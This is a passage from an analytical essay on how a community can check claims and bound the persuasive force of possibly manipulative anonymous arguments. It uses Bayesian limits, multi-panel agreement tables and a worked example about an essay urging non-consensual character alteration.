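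### Checking where a check can succeed

Careful checking is expensive, so a community has to choose what to check. A check is worth its cost if

chance the claim is false × chance the check detects this × harm prevented > cost of the check

If a claim has a 10% chance of being false and would do $1 million of harm if it were, a check that detects 80% of errors is worth up to $80,000. For a moral premise with the same risk and stakes, a check might detect only 5% of errors, so it would be worth up to $5,000. The formula therefore favors checking claims that support important decisions and whose errors are easy to detect.

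An attacker will respond by telling the truth wherever he expects a check and putting the deception in a moral premise or a misleading choice of facts. He may gain from the checks if readers take a clean report on the facts as approval of the whole essay, so the report should list what nobody could check. He could also divide one large change into many decisions that each seem too small to check. Random checks help with this, because a community that checks 10% of small decisions has an 88% chance of examining at least one of twenty.

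Honest outsiders with good evidence do well under this rule, because facts count the same whoever reports them. But an outsider whose case depends on personal experience, like the hospice nurse's, may have nothing a checker can confirm. She may also lack the money to collect data that would make her claims checkable.

### A limit on one unverified source

Hahn and colleagues found that a partly reliable source can change a belief only so far, and Bayes' rule gives a simple upper limit. Let m be the chance that an argument comes from a manipulator who could have made a false claim equally convincing. Even if every honest author were infallible, a convincing argument would still reach the reader with a probability of at least m when its conclusion was false. It can't reach her with a probability above 1 when the conclusion is true, so

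likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / m

The table shows the most that a convincing argument should do to a claim that started at 1%.

| Chance that the author is such a manipulator | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |

The limit applies to everything one author sends. Ten brilliant essays from a possible manipulator are together worth no more than 1/m, because he could have written all ten for a false claim. The limit doesn't apply to anything readers can verify without him, such as a formal proof or a public record.

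To get around the limit, an attacker must pose as several unrelated authors or become someone readers trust more. Honest strangers are less persuasive because such attackers exist. If a tenth of anonymous authors are manipulators, even a perfect argument from an honest one can't raise a claim's probability from 1% to more than about 9%. The argument can still justify a closer look, so the community could let one unverified argument start an inquiry or a reversible trial, but never an irreversible step.

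### Agreement between separate sources

The community could also require several panels to accept an argument before acting on it. The panels should have different funders and owners, and use AI systems from different developers. Suppose each panel accepts 60% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, and has a 5% chance of being captured. Suppose also, as in the table, that the panels' mistakes are independent and that nobody captures them together.

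| Panels that must accept | Sound arguments that pass | Unsound arguments that pass | Chance that captors control enough panels to force acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel alone | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring approval from two of three panels is better than using a single panel in every column. Requiring all three nearly eliminates forced acceptance but blocks most sound arguments. People who profit from the present arrangement would prefer this rule, because one captured panel could veto any change, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three is captured.

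Real panels are less independent than this. A single donor may fund all three through different foundations, and AI systems from rival companies learn from much the same text. If there is a 1% chance that one person secretly controls every panel, requiring more panels can never reduce the risk of capture below 1%. An attacker therefore does best to look for something the panels share. The worst problem for an honest outsider may be a blind spot common to all the panels, which can exist without any attack.

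### An anonymous argument against an old principle

Imagine a community that has held for centuries that nobody may alter an adult's character without her consent. In an anonymous essay, a writer argues that this is a mistake. The writer claims that a safe treatment can remove cruelty, and that 95% of the 2,000 people who received it without consent, under an old regime, were later glad. The writer concludes that their later approval is as good as consent. Most readers find the essay compelling. Before it appeared, the community gave this conclusion a 2% chance of being right.

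The author has no record, so the essay competes for one of the ten places reserved for unknown authors. If 500 people with personhood credentials enter each year, it has a 2% chance of a careful reading. An honest author who entered every year for twenty years would have about a one in three chance of being read carefully at least once. The community could improve her odds by having several AI critics pick out essays with new arguments, but an attacker would then tailor essays to the critics.

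Once the essay wins a place, readers see it alongside essays by well-known authors, with all names removed. This prevents the bias in favour of laureates that Huber's experiment found. Because the proposed change is large and permanent, the community checks the facts thoroughly. Medical archives confirm the 2,000 cases and the 95% figure. Writing the argument out formally shows that it also depends on the premise that approval counts even when the treatment may have caused it. Archives cannot settle whether that premise is true, and an author who wanted to mislead would have good reason to leave it unstated.

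The community estimates a 25% chance that the author is a manipulator who could have argued just as convincingly for a false conclusion. The likelihood ratio is then at most 4, so the argument can raise the conclusion's probability from 2% to at most about 8%. That is enough to justify an inquiry, but not to justify changing anyone's character.

Next, three separate panels receive the thesis and its premises but not the essay, so the essay's wording can't sway them. Each panel builds its own best case for and against the conclusion, so it considers arguments the author may have discarded. If the panels are as accurate as in the table above, the community should update as follows.

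| Panels that accept the conclusion | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 6% |
| Two | 27% |
| All three | 69% |

Nobody can measure a panel's accuracy on moral questions, so these figures depend on guesses, and shared blind spots would make the panels' agreement weaker evidence. Even 69% leaves almost a one in three chance of altering people wrongly and permanently. The community might permit the treatment for volunteers, which the old principle already allows, and ask new panels to reconsider the question ten years later, when the essay's persuasive effect on its first readers should have faded.

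A manipulative author would have had to obtain a credential, win a lottery, keep his facts accurate and propose something that people who never read his essay would defend. He would do better to fund sympathetic philosophers who might join the panels.

The community should also record how much each source contributed to its confidence. Suppose all three panels accepted the conclusion, and a journalist then reveals that the company selling the treatment paid for the essay. The community can remove the essay's likelihood ratio of 4 and keep the panels' verdicts, which lowers the probability from 69% to 36%. If the company also secretly funded one of the panels, the community can remove that verdict too, which lowers the probability to 16%.
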